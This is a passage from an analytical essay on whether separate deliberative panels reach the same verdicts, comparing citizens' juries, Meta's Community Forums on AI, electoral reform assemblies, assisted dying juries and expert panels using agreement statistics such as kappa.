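The pairs in England kept nearly everything constant. Roberts and Escobar (2015), in *Involving communities in deliberation*, describe a looser repeat, in which three juries in Scotland had the same task of drawing up principles for deciding on onshore wind farms. The organisers deliberately chose towns with different experience of wind farms. According to ClimateXChange's (2023) summary of the project, Aberfeldy (18 jurors) had an existing wind farm nearby, Helensburgh (14 jurors) had one proposed nearby, and Coldstream (15 jurors) had neither.

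Each jury met for two days, two or three weeks apart. On the first day an academic gave an overview of energy and climate change. A supporter and an opponent then debated wind power as a source of energy, and a second pair debated wind farms themselves. On the second day the jurors wrote and ranked their principles.

All three juries focused on much the same themes, including Scotland's energy mix, the harms and benefits of wind farms, the quality of the evidence and who should profit. Coldstream and Aberfeldy also said similar things about these themes, but Helensburgh differed. Its jurors rejected onshore wind in favour of other energy sources, although they also set out how officials should measure the effects of any wind farms that were built.

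Roberts and Escobar point out that the juries never had to answer yes or no, which makes it hard to say whether they reached one verdict or two. If agreement means caring about the same issues, all three agreed. But a minister who wanted to know whether informed Scots would accept more wind farms would have heard a different answer in Helensburgh than in the other two towns.

Helensburgh and Aberfeldy heard the same five witnesses, while Coldstream heard two different ones because not everyone could travel to every town. Even so, Coldstream agreed with Aberfeldy, and Helensburgh disagreed with both. Having the same witnesses was therefore not enough to produce the same verdict, although with only one jury in each town, we can't rule out that the choice of witnesses had some effect.

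Having the same witnesses also doesn't guarantee the same information. The jurors worked out their own questions in groups, and each question session lasted only half an hour. Witnesses later answered the remaining questions in writing. Two juries that heard identical presentations could therefore start the second day with different answers. This is also true to some extent of the English pairs.

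The Scottish juries also show that agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the answer is clear. All three adopted their principles by consensus or by large majorities. The Helensburgh jurors had come to hold especially similar views, but Roberts and Escobar judged that their jury had the narrowest range of perspectives and lower-quality deliberation than the other two.

Roberts and Escobar are not very troubled by the split. They argue that the purpose of a local jury is to draw on local knowledge and priorities, and that elected bodies also decide differently depending on who sits in them. This is a fair defence of local juries on local questions, but these juries were given a national task, as Roberts and Escobar acknowledge. On a national question, a policymaker needs some assurance that juries in other towns would give the same answer. Agreement between two towns out of three gives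 only modest assurance, particularly when it's impossible to tell whether Helensburgh differed because of where it is or because of which 14 people turned up.

### How repeatable are panels of experts?

Duplicate panels of experts do not agree perfectly either, so disagreement between juries is not necessarily due to their members being amateurs.

The closest parallel comes from medicine. In a method developed by RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, doctors read a review of the evidence and rate how appropriate a procedure would be for each of hundreds of described patients. They then meet to discuss their ratings and rate the cases again. In 1998 Paul Shekelle and colleagues reported a test of whether separate panels using this method agree. Three nine-member panels rated the same cases for surgery and other procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, and another three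 rated a shared set of cases for hysterectomy.

Any two of the heart panels agreed on about 95% of cases when deciding whether the procedure was inappropriate. That sounds nearly perfect, but most of the cases were not inappropriate, so two panels could agree most of the time without paying any attention to the patient. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

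A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two panels would reach by giving the same proportions of yes and no answers at random. For inappropriate use, kappa was 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. The heart panels agreed much more about which patients needed the procedure, with a kappa of 0.83.

Academic reviewing is less repeatable. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, sent 166 of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, so the observed agreement was 123/166, or 74%. Given how many papers each accepted, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 61%. That makes kappa

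(0.74 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.33

Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 on 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the accepted papers would again have been different.

In the two English pairs of panels on health data, the majorities matched on 12 of 15 uses, or 80%. Chance would have produced 58%, so the same formula gives a kappa of 0.53. That is almost the same as the kappa for doctors judging whether operations were inappropriate, and higher than the kappa for scientists judging papers.

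I wouldn't read too much into the ranking, a careful statistician would say, because kappa depends heavily on which cases people have to judge.

The conference could accept only about a quarter of its submissions, so its committees had to choose between many papers of similar quality. The jury organisers chose uses ranging from helping paramedics spot strokes to helping a health club chain monitor members at risk of a heart attack, and the obvious cases at either end raised the agreement. With only 15 uses, one more mismatch would have lowered kappa to roughly 0.4.

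The experiments also differ in how many separate trials they contain. Each of the 882 conference papers went to its own small set of reviewers, so the experiment had hundreds of fairly separate trials and the 23% figure is precise. A pair of juries is only one trial, even if it votes on many questions, because the same jurors answer all of them.

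## Do the national panels in Meta's Community Forums agree?

The British jury pairs had 17 or 18 people on each side, so chance could explain nearly every gap between them. Meta's Community Forums, deliberative polls the company has sponsored since 2022 on how its products should behave, have much larger panels. Most forums put the same agenda to separate panels in several countries. But each forum has only one panel per country, so the results can't fully separate error from real differences between countries.

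For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov recruited each country's sample separately, and participants deliberated only with people from their own country, in their own language. Chang and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the forum as "four independent deliberations". All four panels, however, used the same agenda and the same software to run their discussions.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
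|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Misleading posts about climate change (a pilot) | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | How AI agents should treat users | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | What people should use AI agents for | India, US | 503 |
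| November 2025 | Glasses with built-in AI | India, US | 580 |

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a purchase. Five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined Meta for the 2025 forum on agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Most of the participant numbers come from Meta's list, which gives 550 for the forum on glasses, but the numbers in Stanford's reports on the two countries add up to 580.

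The climate pilot could have been a useful repeat test, because the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, ran it as three separate online assemblies. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* describes the pilot as a proof of concept.

### What a pooled result can hide

In its announcement of the 2022 results, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gives one worldwide percentage for each proposal it discusses, weighted to represent social media users. Some of these percentages are high enough to rule out much disagreement between countries. By the end, 85% of participants wanted users to be notified when they enter a space with repeated bullying. Countries where no more than half of the participants agreed could therefore make up at most 30% of the weighted sample, even if everyone in all the other countries agreed.

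The other results provide very little evidence of whether the national panels agreed. For example, support for stopping the creators of such spaces from inviting more people reached 49%. Every country might have been almost evenly split, or half might have strongly backed the idea while the other half rejected it. Even a full set of country results would have been imprecise, since 6,488 people across 32 countries is about 200 per country. Under the assumptions used earlier for a panel of 393, two panels of 200 from the same public could easily differ by 0.6 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

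The summaries of the 2024 forum also focus on what the participants had in common. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants discussed nineteen proposals and generally preferred agents that ask before remembering things about a user and are open about what they are doing. They were more willing to let AI help with someone's relationships if the other person knew about it. The 2023 panels drew the same distinction, so it has now appeared in nine countries.

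Comparing forums by their headlines can mislead, though. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants in 2024 preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the same preference in both India and the United States. All four panels in 2023 favoured "standardized responses", with averages between 6.17 and 6.88, but that proposal was about responses that do not draw on a user's personal data or online activity. Someone could want a chatbot that knows local customs but doesn't read their browsing history, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

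### Four countries on chatbots

The 2023 forum allows a much closer comparison because Chang and colleagues print the results for every country. For 26 questions, they give each country's average answer on a 0-to-10 scale. They compare countries only one question at a time, so the totals and correlations below are new calculations from their tables.

After deliberation, the four panels' averages were all on the same side of the midpoint, 5, for 21 of the 26 questions. Judged by majorities instead of averages, the panels matched on 19. On whether users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way they like, for example, the American average was 5.02, but only 41.8% were in favour, compared with 63.7% in Brazil.

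On roughly four out of five questions, Meta would have learned the same thing from any of the four countries. Deliberation did little to create this agreement, since the four averages were already on the same side of 5 on 20 questions. The only question it added was a proposal to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. On that proposal, the averages in Brazil, Spain and the United States began just above 5 and Germany's began below it, and all four ended well below 5.

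Here are the final averages on seven of the questions, with the shift in brackets:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 4.02 (−1.06) | 3.23 (−0.91) | 4.34 (−0.70) | 4.15 (−0.97) |
| Use past conversations if the user knows | 7.76 (−0.12) | 7.10 (−0.25) | 7.67 (+0.49) | 6.96 (+0.09) |
| Use online activity to personalise answers | 6.73 (−0.28) | 3.92 (−0.12) | 5.88 (+0.14) | 5.07 (−0.10) |
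| Use online activity with the user's permission | 7.95 (−0.15) | 6.01 (+0.20) | 7.26 (+0.26) | 6.78 (+0.20) |
| Make chatbots human-like | 5.59 (−0.05) | 4.77 (−0.43) | 5.57 (+0.78) | 4.91 (−0.19) |
| Make them human-like without telling the user | 3.32 (−0.61) | 2.07 (−0.69) | 2.78 (−0.42) | 2.76 (−0.54) |
| Make them human-like if the user knows | 6.54 (+0.40) | 5.96 (+0.05) | 6.27 (+0.90) | 5.66 (+0.10) |

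The panels agreed most firmly about what chatbots may do without the user's knowledge. All four began opposed to human-like chatbots that don't tell the user what they are, and all four became more opposed. By the end, opposition ranged from 64% in Brazil to 79% in Germany. The panels also agreed that chatbots should use past conversations if users are aware of it. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an "overwhelming consensus" on this, which fits the levels of support (at least 74% in every country) but not the shifts, since support rose in two countries and fell in the other two.

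On the five questions that divided the panels, Brazil was always above 5 and Germany always below it. Three were about whether chatbots may give answers that some people find offensive. The other two were about using people's online activity and making chatbots human-like. On both, the panels agreed once the proposal specified that users knew about it or had given permission. Agreement on these versions is probably more useful to a company designing a product than agreement on the basic idea.

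### How far apart the four panels were

As with the British juries, deliberation hardly narrowed the gaps between panels. The gap between the highest and lowest countries averaged 1.05 points before deliberation and 0.97 after. The gap narrowed on 17 questions and widened on nine.

Chance can't account for much of this distance. Among four panels from one public, the highest average would typically exceed the lowest by about 2.06 standard errors. For panels of nearly 400 people the standard error is about 0.15, after allowing for discussion groups, which gives

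2.06 × 0.15 = 0.31

The actual distance was three times as large. National differences are the obvious explanation, but something specific to each country's event could also have contributed.

The panels appear to agree more when compared by correlation, which ignores how far apart their ratings are. Across the 26 questions, the correlation between American and Spanish final averages is 0.95, and the lowest for any pair of countries is 0.88, between Brazil and the United States. Two panels of this size from one public should usually be within 0.42 points of each other. The American and Spanish panels differed by more than that on 13 questions, when chance would produce one or two. On six questions, they differed by more than even the wider allowance of 0.6 points, which includes error from the event.

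The American and Spanish averages were on the same side of 5 on 25 of 26 questions, so a company choosing which proposals to adopt could have relied on either panel. But anyone who needs the precise rating, such as researchers scoring AI models against the American panel, can't assume that the Spanish panel would have given the same one.

### Why the shifts agreed less often

All four panels moved in the same direction on only 10 of the 26 questions. That is more than the three or so expected if each panel had moved in a random direction, but far fewer than the 21 on which their final averages agreed.

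Most of the shifts were small. The average was 0.33 points, ignoring direction, and 65 of the 104 shifts are not marked as statistically significant. The American results suggest a standard error of about 0.15 for a shift, because a rise of 0.29 on one question was significant and a fall of 0.29 on another wasn't.

With errors of that size, a small shift can easily come out with the wrong sign. Suppose deliberation would raise support for some proposal by exactly 0.1 points in all four countries. Each panel would still have about a 25% chance of recording a fall. The probability that all four record the same direction is then

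0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴ = 0.32

So the panels would appear to disagree about two-thirds of the time, even though the four publics were identical in this respect. If the true shift were 0.3 points, all four panels would agree about 91% of the time.

It makes more sense to compare only the significant shifts. At least two countries had significant shifts on 12 questions, and on 11 of those the shifts went in the same direction. A few of these shifts may be flukes, but flukes would be as likely to go in opposite directions as in the same one.

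The size of the shifts was less consistent. The correlation between American and Spanish shifts is 0.65, and for the six pairs of countries it ranges from 0.52 to 0.77. Much of the correlation comes from two questions about acting without telling the user, one on using past conversations and the other on being human-like. Support for both fell sharply everywhere. Without these questions, the correlation between American and Spanish shifts drops to 0.36, while the correlation between final averages drops only to 0.93. American shifts on the other questions would therefore have been little help in predicting the Spanish ones.

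The countries were closer together on shifts than on final averages. The highest and lowest shifts were 0.60 points apart on average, compared with 0.97 for the final averages. Shifts exclude any difference that existed between countries before the event, which brings them closer in points. They still correlate less, mainly because, as in the British juries, they varied less than the final averages did. The final averages ran from about 2 to 8, while only one of the 104 shifts was larger than a point.

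### Spain and Germany on human-like chatbots

The national panels shifted significantly in opposite directions on only one question, whether chatbots should be human-like at all. In Spain the average rose from 4.80 to 5.57, and the share in favour from 38% to 54%. In Germany the average fell from 5.20 to 4.77. Both panels worked through the same agenda, but the German panel went from being more favourable than the Spanish panel to being less favourable.

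Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The shifts differ by 1.21 points, which is more than four standard errors even if the error on each shift was 0.2 instead of 0.15. The largest of 156 comparisons (each pair of countries on each of the 26 questions) can be expected to look large even by chance, but four standard errors would still be very unusual.

Part of the gap reflects a broader difference between the panels. Spanish support rose on 21 of the 26 questions, by an average of 0.30 points, while German support rose on 11 and fell slightly on average. Subtracting each country's average shift reduces the gap to 0.86 points, which is still at least three standard errors from zero.

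The reason for the difference is unclear. Spaniards may find the arguments for a human-like chatbot more convincing than Germans do, or an expert at one of the events may have given an unusually good answer.

The disagreement was also narrower than these figures suggest. Both panels firmly rejected human-like chatbots that conceal what they are, and both supported them if the user knows they are chatbots, with averages of 6.27 in Spain and 5.96 in Germany. The general question didn't specify whether the user would know, so participants had to imagine that themselves.

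### India and the United States on AI glasses

The November 2025 forum on glasses produced a sharper split. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's two reports cover 319 people on the American panel and 261 on the Indian panel. Both panels rated the same 27 proposals, most of them about who should decide how people may use the glasses in public, at work or school, and in private.

The easiest way to see the difference is to put these two panels beside the American and Spanish ones of 2023. The figures are again calculations from the published averages:

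| Comparison | US and Spain, 2023 | US and India, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final averages on the same side of 5 | 25 of 26 | 16 of 27 |
| Shifts in the same direction | 18 of 26 | 18 of 27 |
| Correlation of final averages | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of shifts | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The Indian and American shifts agreed about as well as the American and Spanish ones had, but the levels agreed much less. On average the two panels were 1.80 points apart before deliberation and 1.66 after. Chance could produce a gap of about half a point between panels of these sizes, and the final gap was larger than that on 23 of the 27 proposals.

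The panels agreed on some important points. More than 80% in each country wanted to decide when the glasses record. About 80% in each thought workplaces and schools should set their own rules, up from 63% in the US and 75% in India before deliberation. Neither panel wanted glasses that are always watching and automatically select what to capture. The Indian report's text gives support for that idea as 29.4%, but its table gives 39.4%, and only the table's figure makes the answers add up to 100%.

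Much of the disagreement arises because the Indian panel generally gave higher ratings. Its final ratings averaged 1.43 points higher than the American panel's across the 27 proposals. Subtracting 1.43 from every Indian average puts the two panels on the same side of 5 on 22 proposals instead of 16. Three of the five remaining disagreements concern the role of government. 74% of the Indian panel wanted governments to decide on use in public places, compared with 39% of the American panel. This looks like a real difference of opinion about government.

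It's harder to say why the Indian panel gave higher ratings in general. By the end, 71% of the panel thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, 74% thought governments should decide, 53% thought companies should, and 50% thought the glasses' own AI assistant should. Some participants may have wanted all four to have a say. But people in some places are also more likely to agree with any survey statement, and one answer about the event itself suggests this happened here. Just over half of the Indian participants agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20% of Americans, yet 93% of the Indians called the event valuable. If a habit of agreeing explains the higher ratings, much of the gap between the countries comes from the questionnaire rather than from their views on the glasses.

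The members of the two panels also differed considerably. In the Indian panel, 62% were under 35, compared with 26% in the American panel. Men made up 62% of the Indian panel and 49% of the American one, and city residents made up 63% and 33%. The lab describes both panels as representative of the general population, but most Indians live in rural areas. Comparing the panels therefore means comparing fairly young, urban Indians with a broader range of Americans.

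### The same question in later years

The forums have repeated at least one question, which makes it possible to compare successive panels from the same country. Since 2023 the lab has asked participants whether AI has a positive impact on their everyday life, their work and their personal life, and combined the answers into one measure. The United States and India have each had two panels:

| Panel | Positive before deliberation | Positive after deliberation |
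|---|---|---|
| US, October 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| US, November 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| India, October 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| India, November 2025 | 77.7% | 82.3% |

The Indian panels finished less than a point apart. The American panels finished 7.2 points apart, on opposite sides of 50%. Allowing for discussion groups, the standard error of the American gap is about 4.5 points, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

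In both countries, the two panels were closer together after deliberation than before. The American panels began 11.6 points apart and ended 7.2 apart, and the Indian panels began 6.4 apart and ended 0.8 apart. This is what we would expect if deliberation leads successive panels towards a stable view, but two cases are too few to show that it does.

This comparison also isn't a clean test of whether a country's second panel repeats the verdict of its first. The American panels discussed chatbots in 2023 and glasses in 2025, while the Indian panels discussed agents in 2024 and glasses in 2025. AI also changed a great deal between the panels. The American starting figures differ by about three standard errors, so either opinion had become less favorable by 2025 or the recruiters had reached a different sort of person.

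The question gives clearer evidence about the direction of change. The positive share rose in all eleven national panels that have answered it, counting the two from India and the two from the United States. The increases ranged from 1 point in South Africa to nearly 12 in Turkey, and the final levels from 47% in the United States to 89% in Nigeria. A weekend discussing AI apparently makes people in very different countries somewhat warmer towards it without bringing them to the same opinion. However, the panels also shared a sponsor, a platform and a low turnout, any of which could have shifted opinion in the same direction.

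The American report contains two slips that affect this comparison. The lab writes that the positive share fell by 9.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, but the figures it gives, 54.4% and 47.2%, differ by 7.2 points. It also attributes the 2025 figure to the industry-wide forum on agents in the text, but to the forum on glasses in its description of the table.

The second slip matters because the two forums of November 2025 took place in the same two countries and on the same platform. If both asked about AI's positive impact and had no participants in common, then each country had a nearly matched pair of panels with hundreds of members, far more than any of the British jury pairs. The match would be imperfect because their agendas differed, but opinion would have had little time to change between them. The lab could make the comparison by publishing the two sets of answers side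 by side. It also planned another industry-wide forum on agents for 2026, and repeating the 2025 questions there would show how well a whole set of verdicts holds up with new participants.

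## Do assemblies in different countries answer the same public question alike?

Governments have also put similar questions to separate panels, usually giving them far more time than Meta's forums had. The best-documented case is electoral reform. Between 2004 and 2007, British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario each asked a citizens' assembly how voters should elect the legislature. Members worked on the question for eight months or more, and the three assemblies recommended three different systems.

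Their briefs were similar but not identical. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform had to assess different models and recommend either keeping the current system or adopting a new one, according to its final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004). The Dutch assembly, Burgerforum Kiesstelsel, had to study various systems and say which was most suitable for the lower house, according to its 2006 account of the process. *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*, by Rose, the assembly's academic director, describes a choice like British Columbia's, between the current system and an alternative.

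| | British Columbia | Netherlands | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 | 140 | 103 |
| Final votes | October 2004 | November 2006 | April 2007 |
| Existing system | First past the post | Proportional, from party lists | First past the post |
| Recommended system | Single transferable vote (STV) | Proportional, with a vote for either a party or a person | Mixed member proportional (MMP) |
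| Votes for keeping the old system | 11 of 153 | 16 of 130 | 16 of 103 |

Under first past the post, the candidate with the most votes wins each district, so a party's share of the seats can differ greatly from its share of the vote. The single transferable vote (STV) and mixed member proportional (MMP) systems both bring the two shares closer. In British Columbia's version of STV, each district would elect two to seven members, and voters would rank the candidates. If a voter's favourite was eliminated, or had more votes than needed to win, the vote would pass to the next choice. Under MMP, people vote once for a local member and once for a party, and candidates from party lists fill extra seats to make the totals more proportional. Ontario's design kept 70% of the seats for local members, according to the Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's newsletter, *The Ballot* (2007).

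These verdicts agree in broad terms but differ in detail. All three assemblies rejected their existing electoral system by more than five to one, and all three chose a proportional system. The Dutch already had one and changed little. They kept the size of parliament and the share of the vote a party needs to win seats, and decided against a mixed system with districts. But no two assemblies agreed on the details a government would need to write into law.

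The final votes look more decisive than they were. *Ontario Will Vote on Proportional Voting*, by the American campaign group FairVote, reports that British Columbia's members voted 146–7 to put STV to a referendum and Ontario's voted 94–8 to do the same with MMP. By then each assembly had settled on a single alternative, so a member who preferred the other system could still vote yes because they thought the chosen one was better than first past the post.

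The assemblies diverged even though they had the same aims. British Columbia's report names proportional results, effective local representation and greater choice for voters as its three basic values, and Ontario's chair gave the same three as the aims of its design. Kenneth Carty, a political scientist who directed the work of British Columbia's assembly, told Parliament's Special Committee on Electoral Reform (*Evidence*, 2016) that Canadians had been very clear about these values in reform debates across the country. He said five provinces still came up with five different systems because they combined the same pieces in different ways.

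Of the five provinces Carty compares, only British Columbia and Ontario held citizens' assemblies. New Brunswick, for instance, used a commission. Four of the five recommendations were versions of mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), and British Columbia's was the exception.

### Does local fit explain the three choices?

The fullest study of the assemblies is *When Citizens Decide* (2011), by Patrick Fournier and four colleagues. According to Hayward's summary in *Citizens' Assemblies and Policy Reform in New Zealand* (2013), they attribute the assemblies' different choices of system to differences between their communities. They found no sign that staff or a few vocal members had driven the decisions. If they are right, the three verdicts do not contradict each other, because each was a choice for a different community.

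The Dutch assembly fits this account well. The Netherlands already had a proportional system, so the assembly's members had no reason to want the reform that Canadians were looking for. That difference in starting points explains why the Dutch and Canadian answers differed, without any theory of deliberation.

The account is much weaker for British Columbia and Ontario, the pair that best tests it. Both are huge provinces with remote, thinly populated regions. They had the same voting system and the same kind of parliament, and their assemblies listed the same values. If local features determined the choice, people who knew British Columbia should have been able to predict it, but they expected MMP and the assembly chose STV. Lang (2007) notes that this defied observers' expectations, and that several expert panels had called MMP the natural choice for Canada, partly because it keeps local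 members in very large territories. An explanation that identifies the decisive local features only after the vote could have been made to fit either result.

Members in British Columbia leaned towards MMP at first. Hayward reports that their preference moved to STV during the deliberation phase, which Fournier and colleagues attribute to understandable reconsideration. That may well be right, since members knew more by the end. But conditions in the province did not change over those few weekends. If the assembly had stopped earlier, it might have recommended MMP, and the two provinces would now be commonly cited as an example of agreement.

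Ontario's members did have less time than British Columbia's, who had a whole summer between their public hearings and their deliberations. Ontario's assembly went almost straight from hearings to deliberations and had four weekends for the substantive decisions. Rose thinks it was quite reasonable for its members to feel rushed. Nobody knows whether a longer process would have changed their minds as well.

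The most promising local explanation for the assemblies' different choices is how people in each province felt about political parties. British Columbia's report describes a "groundswell of opposition" to the power of parties over voters. STV suits people who feel this way because it lets them choose among a party's candidates. Ontario's assembly was willing to adopt closed lists, in which the party decides which of its candidates come first. If Ontarians trusted parties more, each assembly picked the right system for its public.

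But Brian Tanguay, a political scientist in Ontario, told the same parliamentary committee that most voters would not tolerate any hint of party elites manipulating the lists. He considered this one of the biggest reasons Ontario's voters rejected MMP in the October 2007 referendum. If he was right, the public in Ontario shared British Columbia's suspicion of parties, but Ontario's assembly didn't, or at least not strongly enough to give up MMP.

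Recent elections are another possible explanation for the different verdicts. In British Columbia in 1996 the party with the most votes lost, and in 2001 the opposition won only two of 79 seats. French (2012) points out in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* that Ontario had seen nothing so dramatic. These results help explain why British Columbia wanted reform, but not why its assembly chose STV, since MMP would have fixed the problem equally well.

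The organisers also set up the two assemblies differently. A committee of Ontario's legislature gave the members eight principles for judging systems, including effective parties and stable government, and the members added a ninth, simplicity and practicality. Ontario's members also heard from three former politicians, one from each party in the legislature. British Columbia's members worked out their basic values from study and public hearings, and had no panel of former politicians. Members told to look for effective parties may well find party lists less objectionable. Because each province held only one assembly, this explanation fits the results as well as local character does.

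The teachers could also have affected the outcomes. French quotes Fournier and colleagues' admission that it's hard to believe the experts had no influence, since members began with almost no knowledge of electoral systems. Three of the book's five authors had worked for the assemblies they were assessing. Carty directed British Columbia's, Rose taught Ontario's, and Henk van der Kolk was one of the two teachers in the Netherlands. They knew the assemblies well, but an outsider should probably have judged whether the teaching was neutral.

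The referendum results don't show which system a second assembly would have chosen, because most of the voters had not studied the alternatives. In British Columbia, 57.7% of voters backed STV in 2005, just short of the required 60%, but only 39% backed the same proposal in 2009. In Ontario, 37% voted for MMP.

A second assembly in either province would be far better evidence. The closest thing to one is a "mini-citizens' assembly" held by law students in Toronto, who also chose MMP, according to YFile, York University's news site. But the students had been doing research for the real assembly, so their agreement shows little about what a separately recruited group would have chosen.

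Local fit explains the gap between the Netherlands and Canada, but it hasn't been shown to explain the gap between the two provinces. Chance in who was selected is also an unlikely explanation for the provincial gap, because assemblies of 103 and 160 people are large enough that chance rarely decides the result when the margins are wide. The remaining explanations are real differences between the publics and circumstances particular to each assembly.

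### Four panels on assisted dying

Rose suspected that Ontario's assembly worked well partly because few members arrived with firm views on voting systems, and wondered how an assembly would work if its members held entrenched opinions. Opinions on assisted dying are about as entrenched as on any public question. The term usually covers both a doctor prescribing a lethal drug for the patient to take and a doctor administering it.

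| Panel | Question, in brief | People | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Should the law let doctors provide or administer a medicine that brings about death, at a person's voluntary and competent request, under certain circumstances? | 15 | March 2018 | 9 for, 5 against, 1 unsure |
| Jersey | Should assisted dying be permitted in Jersey, and if so, under what circumstances? | 23 | Spring 2021 | 18 for |
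| France | Does the framework for end-of-life care suit the situations people face, or should it change? | 184 | December 2022 to April 2023 | About 76% of votes for allowing active help to die |
| England | Should the law change to permit assisted dying? | 28 voting | Spring 2024 | 20 for, 7 against, 1 undecided |

The French prime minister requested the convention in France, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, commissioned the jury in England. The Jersey wording comes from *Should assisted dying be permitted in Jersey* (2021), by the Jersey Assisted Dying Citizens' Jury, and the count of 18 comes from Soleil Radio's *Politicians to debate assisted dying*.

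Although New Zealand has a reputation as the exception, most jurors both there and in Jersey ended up in favour of assisted dying, with 60% of 15 in New Zealand and 78% of 23 in Jersey. Randomly dividing all 38 answers into groups of those sizes would produce a gap at least this wide nearly 30% of the time. The published accounts make the outcomes sound like opposites. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* (Walker, Egan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the New Zealand jury became polarised and could not reach agreement, while ITV News' headline for Jersey was *Citizens' Jury votes overwhelmingly in favour of legalising assisted dying in Jersey* (2021).

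Much of the contrast comes from the juries' instructions. New Zealand's jurors had to look for a common answer and list their main points of disagreement if they couldn't find one, while Jersey's jurors voted. If New Zealand's jury had voted, it would have announced a majority of nine to five for changing the law. If Jersey's jury had been told to look for a common answer, the five people who didn't support the proposal could have prevented a consensus, and the jury would have reported its main disagreements instead.

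The New Zealand jurors moved in opposite directions, which is more surprising than the final count. Beforehand, most were in favour, some were unsure and only one was opposed. By the end five were firmly opposed, and four of these had started out unsure or in favour. Of the nine firm supporters, six had started out unsure or only moderately in favour. The organisers had asked people with strong fixed views not to take part, so the split developed among people who thought they could be persuaded. Comparing only the average ratings before and after could have missed this, because opposing shifts cancel out.

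The choice of witnesses may have led more jurors to oppose changing the law. Three of the seven argued against the change and two argued for it, while a palliative care specialist explained why most of her colleagues opposed it. But jurors heard the same witnesses and moved in both directions, so the witnesses can't have been the only cause.

All four panels had a majority in favour of the principle, ranging from 60% to 78%. This agreement is a weaker test of deliberation than it looks, because panels that only repeated their public's first impressions would have given the same answer. Walker and colleagues note that polls already found majority support in New Zealand, and the same was true in France and Britain.

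The panels agreed less about who should qualify for help to die. Jersey's majority would include adults with a terminal illness or unbearable suffering, as long as the suffering didn't come from a mental condition. England's majority recommended it for people with a terminal condition. Someone with a painful, incurable but non-fatal disease could therefore qualify under Jersey's scheme but not under England's. New Zealand's one unsure juror would have accepted changing the law only for terminal conditions.

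They also differed on who should administer the drug. Jersey and England both favoured allowing doctors either to prescribe it or to administer it. In France, about 40% of the votes were for giving patients this choice, and about 28% were for letting patients take the drug themselves, with a doctor administering it only in exceptional cases. Three-quarters of the French convention wanted a change in the law, but no single version had a majority.

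Safeguards varied too. Jersey's jurors wanted a court or specialist tribunal to take part in each decision, according to Bailiwick Express' *Jersey citizens jury recommend permitting assisted dying*. Government of Jersey (2021) also lists a compulsory period of reflection and a rule that only doctors and nurses may assist. Some safeguards hardly count as findings, because the organisers wrote them into the question. New Zealand's jurors, for example, did not have to decide whether the request should be voluntary and the person making it competent.

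Jersey's procedure at least separates the two levels. The initial report by Jersey Assisted Dying Citizens' Jury describes a first vote on whether to permit assisted dying "in principle", a second on the circumstances, and a final vote for or against under those circumstances. A juror who wanted help for the terminally ill alone could have voted yes at the start and no at the end. Nobody can tell from a single vote how many of the panel members who supported assisted dying would accept the scheme that a parliament eventually writes.

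### Caution about genetically modified food

Probably the best-known claim that panels in different countries agree is about genetically modified (GM) food. In *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (2009), John Dryzek, Robert Goodin and colleagues reviewed panels of ordinary citizens from several countries and concluded that such panels almost always take a more precautionary view than the people who govern them. "Promethean" is their word for confidence that technology will bring progress and that people can manage its risks as they arise.

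Most of these panels were consensus conferences, a Danish format similar to the citizens' jury, in which about 15 people question experts and write a joint report. Denmark, Canada and Australia each held one on GM food in March 1999. Edna Einsiedel and colleagues compared the three in 2001 and found that the panels had strikingly similar concerns, including proper labelling and stronger regulation. No government had coordinated the verdicts, so the similarity is some evidence that independent panels reach similar conclusions.

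But the claim compares citizens with elites, and citizens can all be more cautious than their governments and still disagree with one another. Panels elsewhere did disagree on policy. A British panel gave plant biotechnology qualified support in 1994. A French panel in 1998 wanted labelling and tighter controls but could not agree on a moratorium. In 1999, a majority of a Swiss panel wanted a moratorium on releasing GM organisms. A seed company could have sold its products under some of these verdicts but not under others.

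"Precautionary" is broad enough to describe nearly all of these panels' recommendations on GM food, from a label on a packet to a halt on planting. The juries on AI in health care agreed in a similarly broad way, since they could hardly have asked for weak governance. The finding is much less useful for drafting rules than for judging whether the public will accept GM food once someone explains it. In these panels, explanation mostly didn't have that effect.

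### Forty-four panels on one day

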